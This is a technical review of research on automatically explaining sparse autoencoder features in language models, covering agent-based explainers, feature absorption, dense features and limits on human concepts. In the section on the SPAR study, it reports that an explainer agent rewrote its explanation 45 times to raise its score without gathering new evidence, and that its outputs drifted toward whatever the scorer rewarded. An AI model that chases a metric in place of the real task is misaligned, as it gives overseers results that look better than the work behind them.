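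The pooling is useful because it tests each description's predictions on examples that came from rival descriptions. MAIA's descriptions predicted neuron behavior better than those from the baseline methods, and in many cases about as well as the experts' descriptions. On artificial neurons with known answers, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to the experts'.

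These results support experiments in general, but they concern images, and the main baseline was a small captioning model from 2022. A language model that writes a single description may be a much stronger baseline. *NeuronScope* (2026) makes the same case for text, criticizing both one-shot explanation and choosing the best of several attempts for lacking feedback from activations.

### Evidence from hard features

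*Multi-shot AutoInterp* tests this view on SAE features that are difficult to interpret, where experiments and repeated attempts should matter most. Agents form hypotheses about what a feature responds to, run targeted experiments on new token sequences, and use the resulting activations to refine their explanation over several rounds. The paper reports 7.7% greater prediction accuracy on these features than current automated methods achieve.

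The 7.7% figure is hard to interpret because the abstract does not define prediction accuracy or give a criterion for which features count as difficult. It is also unclear whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. If the older methods had an accuracy of 0.60, a relative gain would raise it to about 0.65, and a gain in percentage points would raise it to about 0.68.

It is also unclear whether the researchers scored the older descriptions again on fresh texts, which matters if they selected hard features by their low scores. Suppose 1,000 descriptions all have a true accuracy of 0.70, and a test scores each on 200 texts. Chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 0.64. On new texts, the same descriptions, unchanged, would average 0.70, an apparent gain of nearly 6 points, or about 9%. Real features differ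 in difficulty, so the effect would usually be smaller. Scoring the old and new descriptions on the same fresh texts would remove it.

The researchers also report that the agents found insightful explanations for features that had at first seemed opaque to the researchers, such as one that activates on tokens representing conceptual parallelism. This pattern might be hard to find in a single pass because parallelism is a relation between parts of a text, so the active tokens in different examples need not share a word or a topic. An explainer that can rewrite a passage could change the subject and the parallel separately to test which one affects the feature. However, the abstract doesn't describe the experiments that led to this explanation, and the researchers themselves judged the explanations to be insightful.

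They conclude that some features once thought uninterpretable may only be unsuited to single-shot explanation, and they have raised their estimate of how many features people can ultimately understand. A few clear successes would show that a feature can be understandable even when a single-shot explainer fails on it. Raising the estimate also requires knowing how often the agents succeed, which can't be determined from an average gain.

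Suppose that 100 hard features each start with an accuracy of 0.60, and that the gain is in percentage points. The average would rise to 0.677 if 22 features improved to 0.95 and the rest stayed the same, or if every feature improved by 7.7 points. More than a fifth of the hard features would have good descriptions in the first case, but none would in the second.

The researchers hope that repeated experiments will help people understand more of the features that matter for safety, and even learn scientific concepts from AI that people had not noticed. The parallelism feature suggests that an explainer can miss a familiar concept when the evidence for it is spread across a passage. Because people already know about parallelism, this example is not evidence about whether they could learn new concepts from AI.

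### Evidence from randomly chosen features

SAGE is better documented. Han and colleagues released it in November 2025 and published it in March 2026 in the industry track of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. It divides the work among four roles, and GPT-5 fills all of them. The Explainer reads the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes several hypotheses, including at least one about what should not activate the feature. The Designer writes a text that should activate the feature strongly if a given hypothesis is correct. The system runs this text through the model, the Analyzer examines the activations, and the Reviewer decides what to do with the hypothesis.

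| Outcome | Test result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Strong activations that match the prediction | Keep the hypothesis as a valid interpretation |
| Reject | Repeated tests produce no meaningful activations or keep contradicting the prediction | Drop the hypothesis |
| Refine | A partial match | Revise the hypothesis and write a new test |
| Refute | Activations that directly contradict the prediction | Keep the hypothesis for now and try a different text to find out why |

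GPT-5 chooses among these outcomes by following written instructions rather than a fixed numerical rule. The loop continues until GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every hypothesis, or until the system reaches its maximum number of turns. The Reviewer can then ask for two or three more tests per hypothesis, such as sentences that should not activate the feature. Finally, the system combines the accepted hypotheses into a description, which can have several parts if the feature responds to several patterns.

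The evaluation used 120 features, ten chosen at random from each of four layers in each of three open models. For comparison, the researchers used Neuronpedia's single-pass method, also with GPT-5 as the explainer and the same source of top examples.

They reported two scores, generative accuracy and predictive accuracy. For generative accuracy, a new sentence counted as a success only if it activated the feature at more than half the maximum seen in the feature's ten top examples, which is stricter than requiring any activation. Their predictive accuracy is essentially the simulation score, averaged over texts the explainer has not seen.

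| Model | Layer | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 7 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 11 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4b | 3 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4b | 7 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
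| Qwen3-4b | 11 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4b | 23 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Generative accuracy rose in all twelve layers, and its average nearly doubled, from 0.30 to 0.59. The largest gain was in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, where generative accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.67. Average predictive accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The gain in predictive accuracy was 0.05 or less in seven layers, and the two methods tied on this measure in layer 11 of Qwen3-4b.

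The researchers acknowledge that the individual figures are imprecise, with only ten features per layer. The direction of the predictive gains is more reliable than their size. SAGE's predictions were better in all eleven untied layers, which would happen about once in 2,000 tries if each layer were equally likely to favor either method.

### Why generative accuracy rose more

SAGE screens its descriptions with a version of the generative test. In its loop, GPT-5 writes a text from a hypothesis, and SAGE keeps the hypothesis if the text strongly activates the feature. The generative test repeats this step with the finished description. Neuronpedia's descriptions are not screened this way before the test.

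The final test uses new sentences, so the gain is real and shows that SAGE is good at finding something that reliably activates a feature. But an overly narrow description can also do well on this test, whereas its omissions would show up in the simulation score.

The small predictive gains may understate what the experiments achieved. Han and colleagues took the test texts from groups with high, medium and low activations, which apparently leaves out texts where the feature never activates. The test would therefore exclude texts with "won't" alone, even though they would count against the broad "n't" description.

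Each score misses a different kind of error, so a pooled test like the one for MAIA would be more informative. The test could combine texts written from both the old and new descriptions with ordinary passages that activate the feature. The scorer would then use each description to predict activity across the whole set. A description that was too broad would wrongly predict activity on texts written from it, and one that was too narrow would miss many of the ordinary passages.

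In three of the four pairs of descriptions that Han and colleagues compare, SAGE improves the original by replacing a general theme with a particular string of text. It narrows a description of negative contractions to "can't", one of land-based habitats and animals to the word "terrestrial", and one of Java exceptions to a description centered on the string "IllegalArgument". The fourth feature concerns code that keeps parallel processes from interfering with one another. SAGE confirmed that this feature does not respond to "He turned the lock on the door", but the original description was already limited to computing.

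Testing near misses can also reveal boundaries that are hard to guess from the top examples. SAGE describes one feature in layer 3 of Qwen3-4b as responding to the word "amnesty" and to a second group of words that includes "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but excludes "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" and "hamster". The included words in the second group all contain "mst" followed by "a" or "r", a pattern that "Amsterdam" misses by one letter. An explainer that could not test such words could easily mistake the feature for one about German cities or parts of the body.

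Most of these features follow simple rules that a single-shot explainer missed. They support the claim that top examples fit too many explanations, but they provide little evidence about how well experiments work on features that have resisted explanation. SAGE doesn't provide that evidence either, because it tested randomly chosen features and reported averages for whole layers. Some of its largest gains were in the layers where Neuronpedia's predictive accuracy was lowest, such as the rise from 0.52 to 0.68 in GPT-OSS-20b. But those layers all belong to one model, and in layer 7 of Qwen3-4b accuracy rose by only 0.02 from a baseline of 0.64.

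The comparison also does not isolate the effect of experiments. SAGE starts with several hypotheses, calls GPT-5 many more times than the baseline does, and gets activations on new texts, and any of these could raise its scores. When the researchers varied the number of starting hypotheses, predictive accuracy was 0.648 with five, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen, so hypotheses beyond the first five contributed little. (The paper says in one place that the main experiments used four and in another that ten is the default.) These results don't measure the value of feedback, since SAGE ran its tests in every case.

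Compute requirements limit where people can use such a system. With ten starting hypotheses, SAGE uses about 26,500 tokens per turn. A single turn for each feature in a dictionary of 16,000 would take 424 million tokens, and the loop usually needs more than one turn. *AnyBottle* (2026), which concerns selecting a few useful concepts from a large set, describes MAIA as impractical for an SAE with thousands of features but practical once only a handful remain. It would make sense to reserve experiments for features that a less compute-intensive first description fails to explain, so their performance on hard features matters most in practice.

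Some of SAGE's results suggest that difficult cases remain. In layers 11 and 23 of Qwen3-4b, about three quarters of the sentences written from its descriptions still failed to activate the feature strongly enough. More rounds of testing might fix some of those descriptions, but others may fail because no short description of the feature is accurate.

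## The view that some features have no short description

Sparse autoencoder training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity but not meaning. On this view, some features are therefore by-products of the training objective, and no explainer could describe them in a sentence, however many experiments it ran.

Research on SAEs gives fairly good evidence that features with awkward boundaries exist. Showing that they cause the low scores is harder. The main evidence is a small study in which neither an agent nor human experts wrote explanations that scored better than single-shot ones.

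### Splitting and absorption

What a feature responds to depends partly on how many other features the SAE has. A concept that takes up one feature in a small SAE may take up several in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting with a simple concept, the first letter of a token. In Gemma Scope, a collection of open SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, they found one feature that activates on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Split features can still have short descriptions, as these two do, but an explainer that sees only a few examples may describe the whole concept instead of the part the feature responds to.

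Feature absorption is more of an obstacle. One Gemma Scope feature appears to activate on tokens that start with "s". As a classifier for these tokens, it has an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). But it doesn't activate on "short". A second feature, which responds to variants of that word, activates instead.

To find out where the first-letter information had gone, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter from the model's internal state. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as the main feature's was, but the "short" feature activated about five times as strongly on "short", so it supplied a similar amount of first-letter information. Switching it off hurt the model's ability to spell "short" far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed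 the probe's direction from the "short" feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

The training objective rewards this arrangement. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short". Assume that they are perpendicular, have length 1, and that f₂ never occurs without f₁. Let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1:

| Learned feature | Detects | Adds to the reconstruction |
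|---|---|---|
| 1 | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| 2 | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

For another word that starts with "s", the internal state is f₁. Feature 1 then has an activation of 1 and feature 2 has an activation of 0, so the reconstruction is f₁. For "short", the state is f₁ + f₂ and the activations are 1 − δ and 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂, which is exact for every value of δ. The average sum of the activations, which the loss penalizes, is

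p₁ + p₁₂(2 − δ)

where p₁ is how often f₁ occurs alone and p₁₂ how often both occur. This sum is smallest when δ = 1, meaning that feature 1 is silent on "short".

Chanin and colleagues also trained a four-feature SAE on artificial data. When the four features in the data occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred in 25% of cases and another in 5%, but only alongside the first, the SAE learned the absorbed version. Absorption lowers the sum of the rates at which the two SAE features are active from 0.30 to 0.25. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in SAEs with more features or with fewer active at once.

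An exact description of the "s" feature would have to list "short" and every other exception. The exceptions look arbitrary because they depend on which other features the autoencoder happened to learn. An explainer that runs experiments could find them one at a time, but each one would make its description longer.

Still, absorption does not explain low detection scores well. Suppose a feature is active in 1% of texts and inactive in a fifth of the texts that fit its description. The description then fits 1.25% of texts, so a perfect scorer would wrongly flag only about 0.25% of non-activating texts, and balanced accuracy would be above 0.99. The problem would be clearer from generative accuracy, which would be 0.80.

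### Features that miss similar texts

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps without using descriptions. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those known to activate it. To estimate this for each feature, they had GPT-4.1-mini read 15 short excerpts that activate the feature and write ten similar texts, then measured the share of new texts that activated it. In early trials they also gave GPT-4.1-mini an automated description of the feature, but this made the new texts less likely to activate it, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

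The researchers sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They kept only features that activated at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still responded to at least 90% of their own excerpts after the excerpts were shortened. This left 2,061 features, most of which had high sensitivity. Among the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (under 2%) on at most a fifth. These figures don't support the claim, for which Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this work, that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity.

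The new texts were good imitations. In a blind test, raters called 79% of those that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of real examples mixed in as a check. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Absorption, which increases with SAE size, may be one reason.

Features with low sensitivity are good candidates for having no accurate short description, because the result doesn't depend on how well an explainer wrote or a scorer read. But GPT-4.1-mini and the raters could both have missed a short rule. The feature that SAGE described as responding to "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but not to "Amsterdam" follows a simple spelling rule, and a writer who hadn't noticed it would produce many texts that fail to activate the feature. The 6% figure also doesn't generalize to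 all SAE features, because the filters removed four fifths of the sample, including rare features and those that need a long context.

Some features had high sensitivity but a low automated interpretability score. Tian and colleagues inspected these features, found that they mostly looked interpretable, and attributed the low scores mainly to noise in the automated evaluation.

### Features that are active much of the time

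SAE features are supposed to activate rarely, but some, called dense features, activate on 10% to 50% of all tokens. They are difficult to describe from activating texts because they activate somewhere in almost any passage.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of dense features in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that point in nearly opposite directions. The topic each feature was active on changed from one text to another. In one text, the first feature was active on facts about a casino and the second on the search for a buyer. In another, the first was active on healthcare and the second on a press conference.

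The researchers tested this by amplifying each feature while the model continued a text. A language model then judged which feature's examples the continuation resembled more. The judge found 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text and 71% when they came from other texts. One interpretation is that the features track which idea in a passage is currently active. That would be a short description, but an explainer comparing unrelated passages would have trouble finding it, and a scorer could hardly apply it to an isolated excerpt.

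Gao and colleagues had earlier found opposite pairs like this one among the densest features of their GPT-2 small autoencoders, and the less dense feature in each pair always seemed uninterpretable. They conjectured that the optimization had failed and that one feature was only canceling spurious activations of the other.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features come from the autoencoder or from the model. They took the internal states from layer 25, removed the directions that the dense features covered, and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared again. Dense features therefore seem to reflect something in the model. Some also have simple descriptions. Certain ones track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, and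 about a fifth of the dense features in layer 25 raise or lower the probability of next tokens that start with a particular letter.

However, the researchers could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of rarer features. Such mixtures would fit the by-product view. A similar difficulty appears outside language models. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, and reports that almost none of the features in one high-frequency band are clearly interpretable.

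### What theory says about recovering true features

A feature would be easier to describe if it matched one of the concepts that the model actually represents. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyze when an SAE can recover such true features. They assume that each true feature is active independently and with the same probability, and that the model stores more true features than it has dimensions. If t lists the strengths of the true features and the matrix P combines them into fewer numbers, the SAE receives only x = Pt. For certain regular arrangements of the directions in P, they prove that the transpose of P is an optimal encoder. The learned activations are then

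f = ReLU(PᵀPt)

In one of their examples, three true features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, while the second and third share a dimension and point in opposite directions. The model's state is therefore (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8), or (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE's features have activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which was the strongest, now looks weaker than the first, and the third has disappeared. True strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same state, so even a perfect decoder could not distinguish the two cases from that state alone.

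The second learned feature is hard for an explainer to describe. It activates when the second true feature is present, unless the third is also present and at least as strong. If these two true features represent unrelated concepts, the exception will look arbitrary.

Cui and colleagues prove that this problem disappears under extreme sparsity, when two true features are almost never active together. In tests with 200 artificial features and a 20-dimensional state, the average number of true features that activated each learned feature fell as the data became sparser. With less sparse data, a learned feature responded to many true ones, so an accurate description would have to list them.

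The theory doesn't show how common this is in language models, because nobody knows how sparse their true features are, or whether the concept of a true feature applies to them. The researchers' conclusion that full separation is "mathematically impossible under realistic sparsity" is therefore stronger than the proofs support. The analysis also leaves out the sparsity penalty and assumes features occur independently, so it doesn't cover absorption.

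### Delphi, an agent and human experts

If many features have no short description, neither a more careful explainer nor a human expert should do much better than a single-shot explainer. Parkhamchuk and Payne tested both in a project for SPAR, a mentoring program for alignment research, and published the results on the forum LessWrong. They used an SAE with 16,000 features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, wrote all the automated explanations and was also the scorer.

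They first read the single-shot explanations that Delphi produced for the first 50 features. A good explanation had to account for most of the feature's activations, fit into one or two brief sentences, survive tests with edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 explanations (38%) failed on at least one of these criteria:

| Problem | Explanations |
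|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input although the feature concerns the output | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

In several of these cases a short description did exist, so the failure came from the explainer. Delphi described one feature as responding to "short substrings", but the feature responds to tokens ending in "u". For another, Delphi used 89 words to list weekdays and time expressions, while the researchers used 14 to describe temporal information in formal event announcements.

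The researchers' agent could test new texts, amplify features and score its own explanations, at a cost of $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. It corrected some of Delphi's mistakes, for instance changing the description of one feature from the preposition "on" to nouns related to television.

For the main comparison, human experts in interpretability also wrote explanations. They used Neuronpedia to test their own texts and to see what happened when they amplified a feature. The three sets of explanations covered the same 27 features:

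| Explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The post's summary gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the experts' figure is their detection score, while the other two are averages over three tests. The experts scored 27 points lower than Delphi on detection and 16 points lower on the three-test average.

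Almost all of this gap comes from detection and fuzzing, where Haiku has to apply the description to texts. On the embedding test, which measures only similarity of content, the experts were less than 2 points behind. This suggests that they identified the right subject, but not necessarily the details.

The researchers also divided the features by token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its most common token. The next table shows scores averaged over the three tests.

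| Class | Token concentration | Features | Best score | Delphi | Agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.5 or more | 5 | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% | 70.0% |
| Moderate | 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 87.2% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| Broad | 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 67.0% |
| Diffuse | below 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 76.2% | 74.2% | 59.5% |

The best score falls by 15 points from narrow to diffuse features, and Parkhamchuk and Payne interpret this as a ceiling that varies from feature to feature. Most classes contain only five features, so one or two unusual cases could change the scores considerably. Parkhamchuk and Payne also claim that the differences between methods grow as features become more diffuse, but their table doesn't show this. Delphi leads the agent by 4 points on moderate features and by only 2 on diffuse ones, and the experts are furthest behind on narrow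 features.

### Why the agent did not do better

The tie between the agent and Delphi is weak evidence for a ceiling, because the agent often did not make full use of its experiments. On one feature it ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then rewrote its explanation 45 times to try to raise its score by 2%, without gathering new evidence. In several other runs it found the correct explanation partway through and then replaced it with a worse one.

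As the researchers revised the agent's instructions, its explanations also became more like Delphi's, because that style scored higher. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.81 across features. The agent also rarely amplified features to study their effects, because what it learned from doing so did not improve detection or fuzzing scores.

A simpler method, a script that tried several explanation strategies for each feature and kept the highest-scoring result, outperformed both Delphi and the agent. This means neither had reached the highest achievable score. It is unclear how much of the script's advantage came from better descriptions, because selecting for a high score also favors descriptions that fit the scorer's quirks.

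### Whether the features or the scorer set the limit

Parkhamchuk and Payne call their results weak evidence that the quality of the features is the limiting factor. The weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total, are noisy, so an explanation that also covers them needs qualifications, which the experts included. If the noise means the features follow no simple pattern, no short description will be accurate. The experts' descriptions may instead have been accurate but too complicated for Haiku to apply.

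The scores for one feature in the study strongly suggest that the scorer was at fault. Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", had a detection score of 97.5%. The experts wrote that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Their description scored 59%, although it fits every text that Delphi's fits and adds only those with "thus far" or "to date". If half of the test texts were non-activating, a scorer that applied both descriptions correctly could produce this difference only if about three quarters of the non-activating texts contained one of those two phrases. That is practically impossible, so Haiku must have misapplied the longer description.

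Another of the experts' descriptions, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% in detection and 26.5% in fuzzing, although it was accurate in manual tests. The detection score is well below chance, so Haiku's answers were related to the feature's activity but in the wrong direction, and reversing them all would have given 69.5%. The description may have been wrong in a way the manual tests missed, but a misreading by Haiku would have the same effect.

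The decline from narrow to diffuse features fits either explanation. If one word causes most of a feature's activity, the description can name that word and the scorer only has to look for it. For a diffuse feature, the scorer has to judge whether a text fits a category. Such a feature can still have a short description, such as "month names in temporal contexts", where no single month needs to dominate. That description scored 95% in detection and 99% in fuzzing. The researchers consider "function words in narrative text" similarly broad, yet it scored only 39% and 68% on another feature. They attribute the gap to the features. But nearly every passage contains function words, so the second description would be of little use to a scorer whatever the feature responds to.

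The simplest test of the two explanations would be to have people or a stronger model apply the same 27 sets of descriptions to the same texts. If the experts' scores rose to Delphi's level or above, the scorer was the problem. Researchers could also construct artificial features that follow a known rule with one or two exceptions, and give the scorer the exact rule. Any shortfall from a perfect score would come from the scorer, and its size would show how much the scorer might be lowering the scores of real features.

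It would also help to test whether people can see a pattern without a written description. Paulo and Belrose (2025) developed such a test, intruder detection, in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. A person or language model sees five excerpts, four of which activate the feature at a similar strength, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

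The two researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, a very small model, and were right 65% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30%, close to chance, on one in seven. Those last features may well have no pattern that people could see in 32-token excerpts. Accuracy was 78% for the strongest activations and lower for weaker ones, but it stayed well above chance even for the weakest, so noisy weak activations don't necessarily lack a pattern.

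In a variation of the test, all five excerpts activated the feature, but one activated it at a different strength. When four excerpts came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the odd one 51% of the time. According to Paulo and Belrose, this rules out the idea that most features have a single meaning and are simply on or off. So a short description may fit a feature's strong activations but miss what its weak ones have in common.

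If experimenters ran intruder detection on the 27 features from the SPAR study, a feature with poor descriptions and chance-level accuracy would be a candidate for having no describable pattern. High accuracy would mean that the feature has a pattern that the description or the scorer failed to capture. Even then, a short description might not exist, because people can sometimes recognize a pattern they can't put into words.

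Finally, researchers can keep the explainer and scorer fixed and change the features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) tested transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a model component's output from its input. With Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer, transcoder features had higher detection and fuzzing scores than SAE features, including for weak activations. Cui and colleagues changed an SAE's training loss to give more weight to dimensions that seemed to have a single meaning, and the average score across the 12 layers of a small model rose from 76.1% to 79.8%.

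In both cases the features themselves made a difference, which supports the view that some of the shortfall comes from what SAEs learn. The gains suggest that some features are hard to describe because of how a particular autoencoder divides up the model's activity, and that dividing it differently could make the same activity easier to describe. They don't prove that the lower-scoring features had no short description, because the new features may also have been easier for the scorer to recognize.

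## The view that some features lie outside human concepts

Dividing a model's activity differently may not help if a feature tracks something people have no concept for. Calling such a feature "beyond human understanding" can mean three different things, only one of which describes a fundamental limit.

### What "beyond human understanding" can mean

The mildest claim is that a person could learn the feature's concept, but no existing word fits it, so a new one has to be invented. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, compare this to the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, a warmth and coziness in company. English has no single word for it, but English speakers can learn what it means.

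A more serious claim is that, for some features, every accurate description is too long for a person to remember or reason with, although a patient person could apply it to one text at a time.

The strongest form of this view is that no description would let a person predict an SAE feature's activation at all. This makes sense only for descriptions that a person could learn and apply by judgment, because someone with the weights of the model and the autoencoder could calculate the activation by hand, given enough time.

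The view also requires that the feature follow a pattern that can be learned. If a feature activated on a random half of all words, no description shorter than a list of those words would help, but people wouldn't be missing a concept. It would be strong evidence of a limit on human understanding if another network could learn to predict a feature from examples but people couldn't, even after good teaching.

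### How accuracy depends on length

Suppose a feature responds to the names of fruit, with some exceptions. In a sample of text with 1,000 mentions of fruit, the feature is active on 680 and inactive on the other 320, which consist of 160 mentions of oranges, 80 of lemons, 40 of peaches, 20 of limes, 10 of plums, and one each of ten rarer fruits. The table shows how accuracy rises as the description names more exceptions.

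| Description | Words | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Names of fruit | 3 | 68% |
| Names of fruit except orange | 5 | 84% |
| The same, adding lemon | 6 | 92% |
| The same, adding peach | 7 | 96% |
| The same, adding lime | 8 | 98% |
| The same, adding plum | 9 | 99% |
| The same, adding the ten rarer fruits | 19 | 100% |

Each of the first five exceptions halves the number of errors, while the last ten words together remove only as many errors as "plum" alone. One way to decide where to stop is to set a price μ on each word and choose the description with the lowest cost:

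cost = errors per 1,000 mentions + μ × number of words

If μ is 30, the best description stops at "peach". If μ is 5, it stops at "plum", and if μ is 0.5, it includes every exception. Whether this feature has a good short description therefore depends on how much accuracy one is willing to give up.

The length of a description also depends on the reader's concepts. Oranges, lemons, peaches, limes and plums all share their names with colors. If the ten rarer fruits do too, the ten-word description "names of fruit that are not also names of colors" is perfectly accurate. A reader with no concept of color would need the full list, and might conclude that the feature was arbitrary. A description can therefore seem too long because the reader lacks a concept. But if the exceptions come from absorption, no new word would usefully shorten the list. The diffuse features on which explainers scored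 worst could be of either type.

### Why networks might have concepts that people lack

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who work at Google DeepMind, start from the premise that people and machines form different concepts, and they expect differences even where the two seem to agree. For example, OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" in 2017 whose activity matched the sentiment of texts reasonably well. The three researchers would give the neuron's concept a new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. If so, an unfamiliar concept could produce a mediocre score because the explainer would choose the nearest familiar concept, and the scorer would make mistakes wherever the two concepts differ.

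Proponents of the view that some features lie outside human concepts point to a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised expert players in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, and to prompts in which changing one meaningless word drastically changes a model's response. These examples show that networks can behave in ways people don't expect, but not that a single coherent concept explains the behavior. A model's sensitivity to a meaningless word could just as easily be an accident of training. Proponents also reject the argument that larger models will converge on human concepts, because systems that outperform people will probably have learned things that people don't know.

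They accept that any concept may have a description in ordinary language, though perhaps a long and cumbersome one. But they object that relying on such descriptions is impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and couldn't form words like "houseboat".

Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, had earlier predicted that alien concepts would appear mainly in very capable systems. Evan Hubinger interpreted Olah's position in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. In his account, the simplest models are easy to interpret, but somewhat larger ones rely on confused concepts because they lack the capacity to represent the right ones. More capable models have clearer concepts, until they reach roughly human-level performance and their concepts become "still crisp but now quite alien". Hubinger thought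 that interpretability might keep improving beyond that point, or at least level off, if a person overseeing the model had AI assistance.

Olah also believed that researchers could translate a whole network into code that people could understand, though the code might be as large as the Linux kernel. Code of that size would be an extreme case of an accurate description that is too long to use.

Many of the features in this debate come from models such as GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, which are far below human level at most tasks. If Olah's hypothesis is right, the features in these models that are hard to explain are more likely to reflect confused concepts than alien ones.

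### Chess concepts shown to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts because programs play it much better than people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They then tried to teach the concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters.

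The researchers represented each concept as a direction v in AlphaZero's internal state, which they found by solving the following problem:

minimize ‖v‖₁, subject to the constraints that define the concept

The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, so minimizing it favors directions that use few dimensions. The constraints can describe single positions or sequences of moves. The researchers looked for new concepts using AlphaZero's network and its search through possible moves. They kept only concepts that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that another AI system could learn and apply.

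Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles before solving new ones based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Reported gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
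| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

These percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. The smallest gain was one extra puzzle. Since all four grandmasters went through the same three stages, practice or easier puzzles in the last stage could account for some of the improvement. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before studying a concept but missed it on a new puzzle afterwards. The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another.

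For one concept, a grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. In one of these puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the opponent's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice possible. Schut and colleagues note that provoking pawn weaknesses this way is not new, and that the novelty may lie in the planned sacrifice. They could explain the idea in existing chess vocabulary, so people already had the words to describe it but had overlooked this combination of familiar ideas.

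The study therefore suggests that people can learn at least some of what AlphaZero has learned that they don't already know. It can't show how much, because the researchers selected concepts that another AI system could learn, and their students were exceptionally skilled.

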